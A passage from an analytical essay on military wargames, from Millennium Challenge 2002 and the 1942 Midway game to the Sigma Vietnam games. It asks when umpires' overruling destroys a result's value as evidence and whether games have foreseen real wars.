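So the fault in Blue's missiles made little difference to the count. Nobody seems to have published a similar correction for the ships' positions or for the defences that operators had turned off, and these could matter much more. Kernan said they might explain the losses to cruise missiles, but he had not yet examined the details. Naval Gazing reaches no conclusion about which account is true, but notes that the command's final report does not mention either fault as the cause of the sinking. It also repeats a claim by the naval analyst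 Stuart Slade that Van Riper cheated by inventing forces during play. That claim is hard to reconcile with Van Riper's statement that Red had to document its capabilities in advance.

The U.S. Naval Institute thought the surprise was plausible because distances in the strait are so short that many small boats could circulate without revealing their target. But hitting all the major ships at once would have taken a lot of coordination. If Red had hit only one at first, the others might have been able to defend themselves.

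Van Riper attributed most of Blue's naval losses to cruise missiles, according to a reporter at Kernan's briefing, although popular versions of the story give much of the credit to speedboats. Van Riper's report lists small boats among several unconventional weapons that "had minimal effects". The exercise is therefore poor evidence that swarms of speedboats can defeat a carrier group, even if Red's count of the ships lost is correct.

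### "Validated" concepts and a scripted ending

Zenko writes that after the Army Times published Van Riper's complaints, senior officials emphasised that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The trade magazine SIGNAL also reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts.

The command's final report ran to 752 pages and was not public for years. Its summary, which the Hoover Institution has published, calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command admitted that it had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory. The report also acknowledges that the changing rules confused players and might have given Blue an advantage.

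This admission shows that Blue did not earn its victory, since it would have won under the script whether its concepts were good or bad. How the other interventions affected the evidence depends on more than whether they were fair, so we need a general test to judge them.

Even the organisers did not consistently claim that everything had worked. Kernan told reporters in September that only two of his four main concepts, the standing headquarters and a group linking commanders with civilian agencies, were ready to go forward. He said effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and that the tools for the operational net assessment did not exist. Myers, who worked for the command and considered the exercise a success, wrote that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale.

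One of the net assessment's apparent successes also had a doubtful origin. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a planned special forces operation as a sign that the assessment could help a commander win without a large force. According to Van Riper, the information had come directly from control's special operations staff, and the organisers worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. In September Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, told reporters that the net assessment had persuaded a commander to target a few individuals instead of launching a conventional attack. This seems to have been the same operation. If so, the command was still using a success supplied by control as evidence a month after the exercise ended.

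### The Air Force's case for the F/A-22

The Air Force spent $42 million on its part of Millennium Challenge, which gave it an argument for the F/A-22, a stealth fighter then still in testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the service sent F/A-22s and B-2 stealth bombers against advanced surface-to-air missiles, and that they opened the way for other aircraft. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded the air forces in the exercise, said that enemy fighters tried to stop the stealth aircraft, but the F/A-22s removed those fighters from the fight. The Air Force then "reset the scenario and did it again with the same result".

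No F/A-22 took part, because the Air Force could not spare any from the test programme. Pilots flew F-15s, an older fighter, and a computer simulation gave these planes the stealth, speed and weapons that the F/A-22 was supposed to have.

The flights could still have revealed a failure in the data links, because sensors had to find real vehicles moving in the desert and pass their positions to real crews. Hobbins reported that the crews hit the priority targets. But the flights could not have revealed that the F/A-22 was easier to detect than its designers expected, because the programmers had entered the expected stealth as a fact, and repeating the flight did not change that. At most, the result supports the claim that if the F/A-22 is as stealthy as planned, crews with this sensor information may be able to use the aircraft against mobile missile batteries.

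The magazine noted that none of the concepts in the exercise received a failing grade, which led some people to question whether the exercise had gone far enough. The Air Force found two initiatives unready, a tool for managing intelligence data and a method of predicting events in battle, but still wanted both.

### Which performance claims survive

The best-supported findings concern equipment that people actually used. Bell flew from Virginia to California in a C-17 while planning the landing with more than 400 commanders and planners, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes as he moved to a ship. The communications system cost about $500,000 to build. Its performance did not depend on how many ships Red had sunk, though everyone involved had matching hardware and software, which would be unlikely in a real war. A device for tracking friendly forces malfunctioned when its aircraft exceeded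 a certain speed. The script could not have caused that fault, and engineers began correcting it.

The Navy ran its own experiment alongside the main event, and Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003) examined its tools and procedures separately in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report*. Their subjects included mine warfare, computer networks and how well sailors slept on a high-speed vessel. How well sailors sleep doesn't depend on who wins the simulated battle, so findings of this kind could be valid despite the scripting if the measurements were sound.

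The claim for the standing headquarters is weaker but has some support. The corps that was due to command Blue left for Afghanistan in June, and Bell's corps replaced it with less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said the standing staff's 55 specialists helped Bell's corps do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. The emergency was real, which counts in the claim's favour. But nobody measured how quickly the corps could have prepared without the specialists, and the estimate came from Kernan, the general who was promoting the idea.

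The exercise provides no such support for Blue's missile defence or for rapid decisive operations as a whole. Van Riper argued that Blue's campaign was neither rapid nor decisive, because Blue took 23 days to assemble its forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. These results do not refute the concept either, because the same scripted events affected how long the campaign lasted and how it ended.

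The most useful result was that Blue's staff failed to anticipate Red's strike. Cash said that control had known about the strike in advance and had watched to see whether the staff would detect it. Bell sensed that something was coming, but his staff, relying on the operational net assessment, did not. They had information that could have warned them, since an assessment dated 15 July had described Red aircraft training over water in a way that suggested a coordinated missile attack on a major American ship. Cash concluded that the operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. The misplaced ships and disabled defences may have inflated the losses, but they cannot explain why the staff missed the preparations. One staff's failure with an early version of the tool does not show that the idea could never work, but it gave Kernan a good reason to hold the tool back.

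## When does overruling a result destroy its value as evidence?

The controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 refloated ships, banned nerve gas and scripted surrenders. Each intervention had a different effect on what the exercise could show, so it is misleading to call them all rigging. An intervention destroys a result's value as evidence for a claim if the result could not have come out differently even if the claim were false. This holds even when the controllers had a good reason to intervene.

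### Four ways to intervene

Control may correct an error in the model. Suppose a software fault lets Red's missiles hit drone boats that are still under cover in harbour, and control notices and gives the boats back. The correction makes performance and standing claims more reliable, because the fault would otherwise have counted against Blue. It does less for behaviour claims. If Red's commander thought he had destroyed the boats and sent his transports to sea, control cannot undo that decision, though the decision is still evidence of what he does when he believes the way is clear. Control also has to look for errors on both sides, because if it investigates only Blue's surprising losses, errors that helped Blue will stay in the game.

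Resetting the game so that play can continue does not harm the original result as evidence, provided someone records it. If Red sinks the navy's boats on the first morning and the control team restores them so that two hundred participants can use the rest of the week, the navy has still learned that Red might be able to sink them. Later play shows only what could happen if the boats survived that morning. The final score can't support a standing claim, because it leaves out Red's greatest success. Players who have seen the boats restored may also take risks they would otherwise have avoided, which weakens claims about their behaviour.

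When control forbids a move, the result holds only against an enemy who does not make that move. Banning the empty ferries that Red used as decoys would ruin a claim about the boats' performance, because the ferries exploit a weakness in the boats. It would also ruin a claim that the boats put Blue ahead. Banning a raid on a distant oil terminal might not matter to either claim. For a claim about how players behave, the absence of a forbidden move is not evidence, but a player's request to make it is worth recording. A Red commander who asks to send ferries has shown that an opponent could think of the idea, even if control refuses.

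Imposing an outcome weakens claims about performance and standing the most. If control announces that the boats have sunk the invasion fleet, nobody learns whether they could have done so or which side is ahead. But the announcement can still help a researcher study behaviour. To find out how players respond to losing a fleet, the researcher has to make sure they lose one, preferably in the same way in every run. The behaviour claim fails only if control also dictates the response, for example by ordering Red to surrender.

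### The effect on the numbers

The navy in the earlier example gave its boats a 50 per cent chance of working. Blue won 80 per cent of runs if the boats worked and 40 per cent if they did not, so an honest win raised the navy's estimate of that chance to 67 per cent.

Now suppose control reverses half of Blue's losses, choosing them at random. If the boats work, Blue loses 20 per cent of runs and control turns half of those into wins, so the staff report a win 90 per cent of the time. If the boats do not work, Blue loses 60 per cent of runs, and the staff report a win 70 per cent of the time. The navy's belief after a reported win is then:

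P(works | reported win) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

| Blue losses that control reverses | Reported wins if the boats work | Reported wins if they do not | Belief after a reported win | Belief after a reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Half | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 94% | 51% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | No losses to report |

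A loss that control allows to stand is as strong evidence about the boats as it would be if control never overruled a result. Blue is three times as likely to lose with bad boats as with good ones, and reversing losses at random does not change that ratio. An outsider who suspects the staff of favouring Blue should therefore discount Blue's wins but take its defeats seriously. The exact figure of 25 per cent depends on control choosing at random which losses to reverse. If control reverses the losses that make the boats look worst and leaves those caused by bad weather, the remaining losses are weaker evidence about the boats.

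Most of the harm comes from not knowing which wins are genuine. Suppose 100 navies each run one game, and controllers reverse half of Blue's losses. Eighty navies report a win. Sixty of those wins are real, and the boats work in 40 of the 60. The other 20 are reversed losses, and the boats work in only five of them. A reader with control's log can tell the two groups apart, and should put the chance that the boats work at 67 per cent after a real win and 25 per cent after a reversed loss. Without the log, the reader can only combine the groups, which gives 45 out of 80, or 56 per cent.

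Honest corrections can also mislead if control makes them selectively. Suppose software faults flip one result in five, in either direction, and control finds and corrects only the faults that cost Blue a win. Each correction is accurate, but some of Blue's reported wins are still false, so a reported win raises the navy's belief to 62 per cent instead of 67.

Banning a move weakens the evidence by making bad boats look better. If the ferry trick is the main way to beat bad boats, a ban might raise Blue's win rate with them from 40 to 70 per cent and leave its win rate with good boats at 80. A win would then raise the navy's belief that its boats are good to only 53 per cent, even though control had not overruled any result.

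### The Midway game

The best-known case of overruling took place a month before the Battle of Midway. From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, hosted a game aboard the battleship *Yamato* for the officers who would carry out his plans. The officers were to capture the American base on Midway and land in the Aleutian Islands, then move on to New Caledonia and Fiji, strike Australia, and finally take Johnston Island and Hawaii. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

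The usual account of the game comes from *Midway: The Battle that Doomed Japan*, by two Japanese officers, Fuchida and Okumiya. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) is part of a series on a naval wargaming blog that quotes the passage in full. While the Japanese carriers' aircraft were away attacking Midway, land-based American bombers attacked the carriers. Okumiya, an umpire, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, sinking the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which left *Akagi* slightly damaged and *Kaga* still sunk. When the players reached the New Caledonia and Fiji operations, *Kaga* was back in the game too. Fuchida and Okumiya write that Ugaki's side also changed rulings on air fighting, "always in favor of the Japanese forces".

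In the real battle, on 4 June, American dive-bombers fatally damaged *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two other Japanese carriers. The game has since become a standard story about commanders who refuse to accept bad news.

Rob Doane, the curator of the Naval War College Museum, thinks the story is unfair to Ugaki. He explains in the museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* that the attackers in the game were land-based bombers from Midway. In the battle, B-17s from Midway found the Japanese carriers, much as in the game, and dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs without hitting a ship. Bombs dropped from high altitude seldom hit a ship manoeuvring at speed. Cox (2017) reports in *Battle of Midway*, a history published by the US Navy, that the torpedo planes and dive-bombers based on the island also failed to score a hit. The dive-bombers that destroyed the Japanese carriers came from American carriers.

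So nine hits was far too many, and even Ugaki's three was generous to the Americans. Rubel calls the umpires "perfectly justified" because they were stopping an improbable dice roll from deciding the game. On that account, the reduction corrected an error. But according to Doane, Ugaki reduced the hits because he believed the Americans would not be so aggressive and was confident that the carriers could defend themselves. Neither reason concerns the accuracy of high-altitude bombing, so his lower number may have been more accurate only by luck.

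He also changed a single result without changing the rule that produced it. If the dice made high-altitude bombers too accurate, they would have done the same for Japanese bombers. The Royal Navy's 1921 wargame rules, which the blog also quotes, offered a better principle. The staff were to take back a move that resulted from the unreal conditions of the table, but not a mistake that officers could make at sea, for example because of poor visibility.

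*Kaga*'s return was a reset. According to a reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis*, the naval analyst Alan Zimm considers it appropriate because the officers could not rehearse the Fiji operation properly without the ships assigned to it. That is a good reason to reset a rehearsal, but it does not make the game evidence that Japan could carry out all the operations in sequence, since losing a carrier in one would affect the next. After its real losses at Midway, Japan postponed the South Pacific operations and later cancelled them.

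The most damaging charge may be the least repeated one, that there was a habit of changing air combat results in Japan's favour. The poor record of high-altitude bombing can excuse the change from nine hits to three, but not that habit. If Fuchida and Okumiya are right about it, the Japanese victories in the game were weak evidence for the plan, even though Ugaki's most famous ruling was sound.

### How good is the testimony?

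Doane also objects that we may not know what happened in the game. No records of it survive, and Fuchida, the only witness he knows of who wrote about it, has proved unreliable on other matters. Fuchida claimed that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive-bombers arrived, but official records show that the Japanese planes were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard USS *Missouri*.

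Fuchida is not the only witness, because according to the book itself, his co-author threw the dice. But the two men are not independent witnesses, since they wrote the book together. The blog's author suspects that they wanted to protect Yamamoto's reputation, and their own, by shifting blame to Ugaki.

Historians also disagree about how harshly to judge Fuchida. Jonathan Parshall attacked his credibility in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"* (2010). Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called Parshall's work unsound and objected to his aim to "bury Fuchida". Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in their dispute was whether Fuchida had demanded another strike on Pearl Harbor, so settling that dispute would not establish what happened aboard the *Yamato*.

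The US Navy's history page still gives a simpler version of the Midway game. Cox writes that the officer playing the Americans did "exactly what Nimitz did" (Admiral Nimitz, the American commander, positioned his carriers in ambush near Midway). The umpire ruled these actions impossible and reversed the Japanese losses. If this account is true, the result the umpire threw out was an accurate warning about carriers, not a lucky roll for land-based bombers.

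But the evidence for this version is even weaker. The blog traces a very similar story, in which American carriers came out early and hit three Japanese carriers, to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese naval officer. He reported it secondhand, without naming a source or saying when in the games it happened.

Japan did get a warning about American carriers that nobody overruled. On 25 May, shortly before the carrier force sailed, the staff played the game again. This time the American carriers came out, and Japan sank both but lost one of its own and had two others damaged. Such losses would have upset the schedule for the rest of 1942. Yamamoto accepted assurances from the staff of Admiral Nagumo, the carrier commander, that they could cope.

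Rubel says the planners seem to have ignored the possibility of a carrier ambush, which should at least have led them to search more widely. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* disagrees and says the games led to an order for Nagumo to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships. During the battle, however, he began rearming his reserve aircraft for a second attack on Midway before he knew American carriers were nearby. A result that isn't overruled keeps its value as evidence, but people may still fail to act on it.

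### British tanks and the 1934 exercise

Between the world wars, British officers disagreed about the value of tanks. Some believed that fast armoured formations could fight largely on their own, deep behind an enemy's front line, while others wanted tanks mainly to support infantry. The army tested these ideas in live exercises, where umpires had to decide what bombs and shells would have done to the vehicles.

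In 1927 the British army set its new Experimental Mechanised Force against an infantry division and a cavalry brigade in southern England. The force's fastest vehicles covered 40 miles and captured the bridges that the rest of the force needed. The force then camped for the night while its opponents kept moving. Its scouts saw them but had no radio, and the motorcycle carrying their report broke down. By the time the force's commander heard the news, half of the enemy column had crossed the River Avon. Part of the column reached its objective the next day and won.

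The motorcycle really broke down, without an umpire's ruling, so the army could trust the lesson about communications. Radios later solved much of the problem. *The Army Before Last* (Megargee, 2000), a study of British military policy between the wars, reports that in 1931 Brigadier Charles Broad directed an entire tank brigade through thick fog from his own tank.

The September 1934 exercise was much more controversial. Major-General George Lindsay led an improvised Mobile Force, mainly a tank brigade and a motorised infantry brigade, against an infantry division with cavalry and armoured cars. He had to cross a defended canal, raid targets behind the enemy's lines, and still be ready to fight a battle. The exercise began at 2 a.m., which left only four hours of darkness for a long approach. Lindsay's infantry drove 50 miles by night and easily captured the canal crossings, but lost surprise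 while waiting for the tanks. The next afternoon, the umpires ruled that air attacks had made the whole force retreat. The defenders blocked the roads behind the force, but it split up and escaped.

Basil Liddell Hart, a retired officer and journalist who campaigned for armoured warfare, later wrote that the rules were biased against the Mobile Force and that its defeat harmed the development of British armour. Historians have given the first claim some support. Megargee writes that the results were disappointing partly because the final exercise did not test the force fairly. Percy Hobart, who commanded the tank brigade, played down the unfairness and accepted that the authorities wanted to restore the morale of the troops without tanks.

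If that was the umpires' motive, they imposed the retreat rather than estimating what aircraft could do to tanks, so it was no evidence that air attack could stop an armoured raid. Nor was it evidence of whether Britain was ahead of Germany, since both sides were British. The night drive, the tanks' late arrival and the force's command problems were better evidence because they really happened. Lindsay had no staff of his own, the staffs of his two brigades quarrelled, and Hobart rejected a plan that would have divided his tanks among mixed columns.

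Even with fairer umpires, the exercises would have been an incomplete test. The historian John Plant has pointed out that exercises in England generally lacked the minefields, demolished bridges and other obstacles that tanks would meet in war. A victory for the Mobile Force would therefore also have deserved somewhat less weight as evidence.

Liddell Hart's claim about the consequences is less well supported. J. P. Harris, whose *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995) Megargee considers the most balanced account of the subject, found that the exercise did not turn the General Staff against armour. The following month, the head of the army decided to form a mobile division. Lindsay lost his influence over policy, however, so the exercise may have harmed his career more than the army's adoption of tanks.

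The historians Megargee and Searle offer other explanations for Britain's loss of its early lead, and none depends on the umpires' ruling in 1934. Megargee mainly blames governments that underfunded the army and avoided planning for a land war in Europe. He also criticises the army's decision in 1935 to divide its armour between infantry support and a mechanised cavalry. In *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, Searle blames the suppression of a tank training manual that year and the choice to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. In *Reactionaries or Realists?* (2023), Searle notes that historians of British armour have tended to reject Liddell Hart's view that a "cavalry mentality" disrupted mechanisation, but thinks the cavalry did delay the creation of a balanced armoured force.

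### What control needs to record

A run is still usable as evidence after a result is overruled if a later reader can use the record to reverse the change. Downes-Martin proposes recording umpires' decisions as if the umpires were players, which would provide some of the information needed to do this. The surviving accounts of the Midway game provide much less.

| What to record | What we know about the Midway game | Why it matters |
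|---|---|---|
| The original ruling, with the rule and dice roll behind it | Nine hits, according to a book written years later; the hit table is missing | A reader can count the result as it first stood |
| The exact change | Nine hits became three; *Kaga* later returned | A reader can tell a correction from a reset |
| The reason, written before play resumes | Only later accounts of Ugaki's motives | A reader can judge whether the reason concerned the weapon, the schedule or the sponsor's wishes |
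| Results that control checked but did not change | None | A reader can see whether control examined both sides' good luck |
| Moves that control refused | One disputed story about American carriers | A reader can see which options the result leaves out |
| What the players knew and had already decided | Almost nothing | A reader can tell which decisions followed from a false or altered result |

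When the staff overrule a result, they should write down the reason immediately, because people find better reasons afterwards. Doane could defend Ugaki by pointing to the B-17s' performance in the battle, but Ugaki could not have known about that in May. If he had written then that high-altitude bombers rarely hit moving ships, the note would have shown that he was correcting an error, and other officers could have checked his claim against earlier attacks.

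The staff should count a reversed loss as a loss unless they reversed it to correct an error. They should also keep results from before and after a reset separate, and save the positions of all forces when they intervene so that another group can continue from the original result. After the Midway game, for instance, a second group could have tried to reach Fiji without *Kaga*.

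## Have past games foreseen how new weapons and wars would turn out?

A good record shows what happened in a game, but only a later war can show whether the game was a useful guide to real events. It is easy to get the comparison between game and war wrong. Suppose the navy with forty drone boats goes to war ten years after its games. The enemy sends empty ferries ahead as decoys, and a retired officer remembers that Red did the same in one of the games.

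Before crediting a game with foresight, we would want a record written at the time, because people remember the parts that came true. The war should also resemble the scenario, with similar forces and aims. We would need to count the game's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. It also helps to know what people who had never played expected, since a correct prediction is weak evidence of foresight if it only repeats common opinion.

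Counting the misses matters most when there are many games. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College held 136 strategic and operational games, 127 of them against Japan, according to *America Adapting*, a study published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. If a certain kind of attack had a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any one game, the chance of it appearing at least once in 127 games would be 1 − 0.97¹²⁷, or about 98 per cent. Somebody could therefore probably have found a game that included whatever happened in the war.

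Brewer's *Gaming* (1974), a RAND paper written for a conference on forecasting, argued that games should not be judged as forecasts. Games generally cannot predict the single most likely outcome, with its date and size. Brewer thought they were better for exploring what might happen if nobody intervenes, or if governments respond in various plausible ways. He compared checking a game's outcome against events to betting on horses, and thought it inappropriate to demand strict validation.

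The distinction is sound but too lenient on games. A list of contingencies is not wrong just because one of them never happens, but it can leave out what does happen or be so long that nobody knows what to prepare for. Researchers can check for both problems.

### The American naval games

The interwar games at the Naval War College are the best evidence that wargames can foresee how new weapons and wars will turn out. Student officers played both sides, and each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for war with Japan. Until 1934 the college was part of the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the US Navy, who used it as a laboratory. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) is the fullest account and draws on all the surviving games of the senior course.

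Aircraft carriers were then so new that nobody knew how to fight with them. Players lost huge numbers of aircraft, and before the war the US Navy set up programmes to train enough pilots to replace such losses. Japan trained few pilots until 1944. Players also found that bombs often put flight decks out of action. The early rules assumed that only a shipyard could repair them, so the US Navy looked for decks that could be repaired quickly. One student, Roscoe MacFall, devised a circular formation that could face attack from any direction, and his classmate Chester Nimitz persuaded the fleet to adopt it. The formation later suited carrier warfare very well.

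The rules sometimes gave aircraft abilities they did not yet have, and officers who flew complained. Friedman considers these optimistic rules more a virtue than a vice because aircraft improved so fast. The same rules would have misled the players if progress had stalled.

The most influential game took place in 1933. The American war plan was to sail straight to Manila and relieve the Philippines, and the larger American fleet beat the Japanese as usual. But Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, noticed that most of the American battleships had underwater damage and no dock nearby. The Japanese could go home for repairs and return to win. As Friedman explains in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), the Chief of Naval Operations responded by changing the plan to a step-by-step advance that seized bases on the way, which is broadly how the United States fought from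 1943.

A tally of victories would have supported the old plan, so the game was useful because someone looked past the score. But nobody can check Van Auken's forecast, because the US Navy never tried the direct route. Warnings often can't be tested once leaders change their plans in response.

The US Navy also held 21 live exercises called Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940. In January 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* approached the Panama Canal with a single cruiser as escort and launched about 70 aircraft from 140 miles away. The attack was a complete surprise, and the umpires ruled that it had destroyed two sets of locks. Soon afterwards, enemy battleships and then a submarine found the carrier, and each "sank" it.

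The other carrier, *Lexington*, had already blundered to within 15 miles of enemy battleships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* says the umpires should have ruled her sunk but called her heavily damaged to keep her in the exercise.

This exercise showed fairly well what carriers could do to a defended base and how easily a navy could lose them. Japan opened the Pacific war with a surprise carrier raid on Pearl Harbor. But the exercise also included a gun battle between *Saratoga* and *Lexington* at a range of nine miles. No two carriers fought a gun battle in the war, so anyone who credits the exercise with foreseeing the raid should also count this as an error.

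### What the naval games missed

Curry has replayed many old naval games and compared the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with the Pacific war. The table combines some of his findings with Friedman's.

| What the games led officers to expect | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decisive battle between battleships | Many smaller actions, dominated by air power |
| Gun battles mostly by day | Gun battles mostly at night, which suited the Japanese |
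| One commander closely controlling the fleet | Sudden torpedo hits that forced captains to act for themselves |
| A carrier is probably doomed once enemy aircraft find it | Radar allowed fighters to defend carriers |
| No carrier raid on Pearl Harbor in any surviving game | The raid that began the war |
| No mass suicide attacks | Kamikaze attacks from late 1944 |

Curry also writes that aircraft had only a minor role in the 1936 material, whereas Friedman describes scenarios full of them. Friedman's evidence is better on this point, because he read accounts of play from the whole period, and Curry himself warns against judging the games by their rules alone. But Friedman agrees that the college never foresaw carriers replacing battleships as the most important ships.

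Even a correct forecast did not always help. Players in the games often faced massed torpedo attacks at night, yet the US Navy suffered badly from such attacks in the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943. It had held few night exercises because they were dangerous, and the games moved too slowly to convey the confusion of a real battle. Live exercises also missed problems, and Powers points out that prewar torpedo exercises did not reveal the faults in the torpedoes that American submarines took to war.

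The college's staff could also skew a game to support an argument. Its president after the First World War, Admiral William Sims, used game data to claim that the United States had got a bad deal in the 1922 naval treaty. Friedman found that Sims had credited British ships with guns much more powerful than their real ones. The American fleet did better with the correct figures.

Friedman argues that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to victory. He contrasts the college with its British counterpart, where students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. But the two navies also differed in money, geography and likely enemies, so the comparison cannot show how much the games contributed.

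Writers who credit the games with foresight usually cite Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II. He said at the Naval War College that officers had played the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes. Curry dates the speech to 1950, but the Hoover Institution cites a 1960 lecture in the college's archive. Sea History (2020) also gives 1960 and adds that Nimitz was trying to please his audience.

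Nimitz was a graduate praising his old college long after the war, and he mentioned one thing the games missed, while Friedman and Curry list many. His phrase "so many different ways" would also fit games that covered many possibilities without identifying the right one. The remark is good evidence that a senior commander felt the games had prepared him, but poor evidence that they were accurate.

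### Right about Vietnam, but ignored

The Sigma games had little influence even though events bore them out, the reverse of the 1933 game. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran them from 1962 to 1967 to explore a war in Southeast Asia. According to the archive's description of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people played two moves under free adjudication between 6 and 9 April 1964. The agency held another game that September. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

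Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the American team kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and the control staff kept ruling that the North would not give up, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. The staff also warned that the government would need strong support from Congress and the public. Jacquelyn Schneider said on a Hoover Institution podcast in October 2024 that the April game pointed to a war lasting years and involving more than 500,000 American troops.

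The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam by 1968. North Vietnam did not give up, public support in America fell, and the last American combat troops left in 1973.

Sigma does well as a forecast. The staff wrote their reports beforehand, and the government then tried much the same strategy as Blue. The war was a less fair test of LeMay's complaint that the games gave too little weight to air power, because he wanted much heavier bombing than President Johnson at first allowed.

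Other claims for Sigma need more care. The Hoover Institution says that the games correctly predicted the dates when the bombing would start and Marines would land at Da Nang. But the staff of a crisis game often set its calendar, and Sigma's staff may have known what their colleagues were planning. Schneider and Ganz also quote the game director's 1964 comment that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment". He meant punishment that South Vietnam could inflict with its own aircraft and commandos, so he was not forecasting the effect of American bombing.

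It is also unclear how much playing the games added. Under free adjudication, the finding that bombing would fail was largely the control staff's own judgement. CIA analysts were writing pessimistic estimates without playing any games, and Ford, in *The US Decision To Go Big*, says those estimates also look sound in retrospect but had no audience at the time.

Some players did change their minds. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown they were ineffective. John McCone, the director of the CIA, also lost confidence in bombing. But Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, dismissed the games, and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results reached Johnson.

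Schneider thinks games most influence people who have not yet made up their minds, and McNamara already knew what he wanted. She also concedes that sceptics have a point, because the control staff had to guess how much bombing North Vietnam could endure and how American voters would react, and nobody could model either. Their guesses were right but may have been lucky.

### Japan's study of its own defeat

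Japanese leaders received a similar warning in 1941. The Total War Research Institute, a government school founded the year before, had about 35 young officials, officers and company employees act as a cabinet facing war with the United States. The mock cabinet worked through figures for oil, shipping and industry and concluded that Japan would do well at first but lose a long war. The best-known account of the exercise is a 1983 book by the writer Naoki Inose, who interviewed some of the participants.

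The students presented this to the real cabinet in late August. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, is said to have replied that it was only a desk exercise and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 against expectations. He became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December. The war then went much as the students had described, with early victories followed by a shortage of ships and fuel.

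The unlikely victory Tojo cited does show that such forecasts can fail, but it gave no reason to think this one would. The details of the meeting come largely from the participants' memories, and Brewer remembers the institute differently, as an example of using games to support what an organisation already wants. Still, Friedman also writes that Japan's own analysis showed it would lose, so its leaders do not seem to have gone to war for lack of an accurate forecast.

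### Four answers about one tank

Most professional games are much less famous than these, and Curry found serious errors in many of them. He compared several sets of rules that Western armies used between 1976 and 1984. Each gave the chance that a Soviet T-62 tank would hit and destroy a stationary British Chieftain at 750 metres. The chance was 96 per cent for a single shot in the British rules and 69 per cent for a 40-second turn in the American game *Firefight*. For a 30-second turn, it was 50 per cent in the Canadian game *Contact!* and 6 per cent in the American *Dunn Kempf*.

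Different turn lengths could explain much of the gap between *Firefight* and *Contact!*, but not the rest, because the highest figure is for one shot. At least two of the four must have been badly wrong, and an officer's view of which side had the better tank could have depended on which game he played. Curry did not compare the figures with combat data, so we don't know which was closest. He does cite research finding that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and ten times worse in exercises than on a firing range. A designer who relied on range results could overestimate accuracy in battle by a factor of a hundred.

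Curry thinks games of whole campaigns had an even larger flaw. While playing a hobby game that tracks supplies, he noticed that the Soviet side had too few trucks. An attacking Soviet tank division needed over 1,000 tons of supplies a day. By 1980 it had 1,500 vehicles to carry them, but before 1973 it had only 250. Curry calculates that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days, and none of the games he could examine reflected this.

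If he is right, years of games overstated how far ahead the Soviet Union was. But most of the campaign games from that period are lost or still classified, so some may have included the trucks. The war also never happened, so neither his calculation nor the games have been tested.

Curry nevertheless calls wargames invaluable, mostly for reasons that do not depend on their accuracy. Building a game forces its designers to analyse a problem thoroughly. Players practise making decisions under pressure, find out what information they need, and see the situation from the other side. These are good reasons to hold games, but they are not evidence for a claim about the T-62.

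One of his examples did produce reliable findings about weapons. From 1942, Captain Gilbert Roberts of the Royal Navy and his staff re-enacted recent U-boat attacks on a floor in Britain. They used the escorts' reports to work out where each submarine must have been, then looked for the tactic most likely to catch it. They taught the tactic to escort commanders, who tried it in the Atlantic and sent back new reports. An error in the game would soon have shown up at sea. Designers of games about new weapons have no combat reports to check their games against in a peacetime technology race.

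### Ukraine and the Gulf

Classified games about current conflicts can rarely be checked this way, so Curry used two commercial games about Ukraine. Joseph Miranda's *Millennium Wars: Ukraine* (2003) assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately send as many. In 2020, Curry called this scale "completely wrong", because the fighting that began in 2014 mostly involved small units, drones and propaganda.

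Two years later, Russia invaded with a force that Western governments put at 150,000 or more. NATO sent weapons but no army, so Miranda was right about Russia but wrong about NATO. The assessment of his game changed because Curry had compared it with only the first part of a longer conflict. A forecast without a date can look wrong for twenty years and then come partly true, which is a reason to give it less credit for being right.

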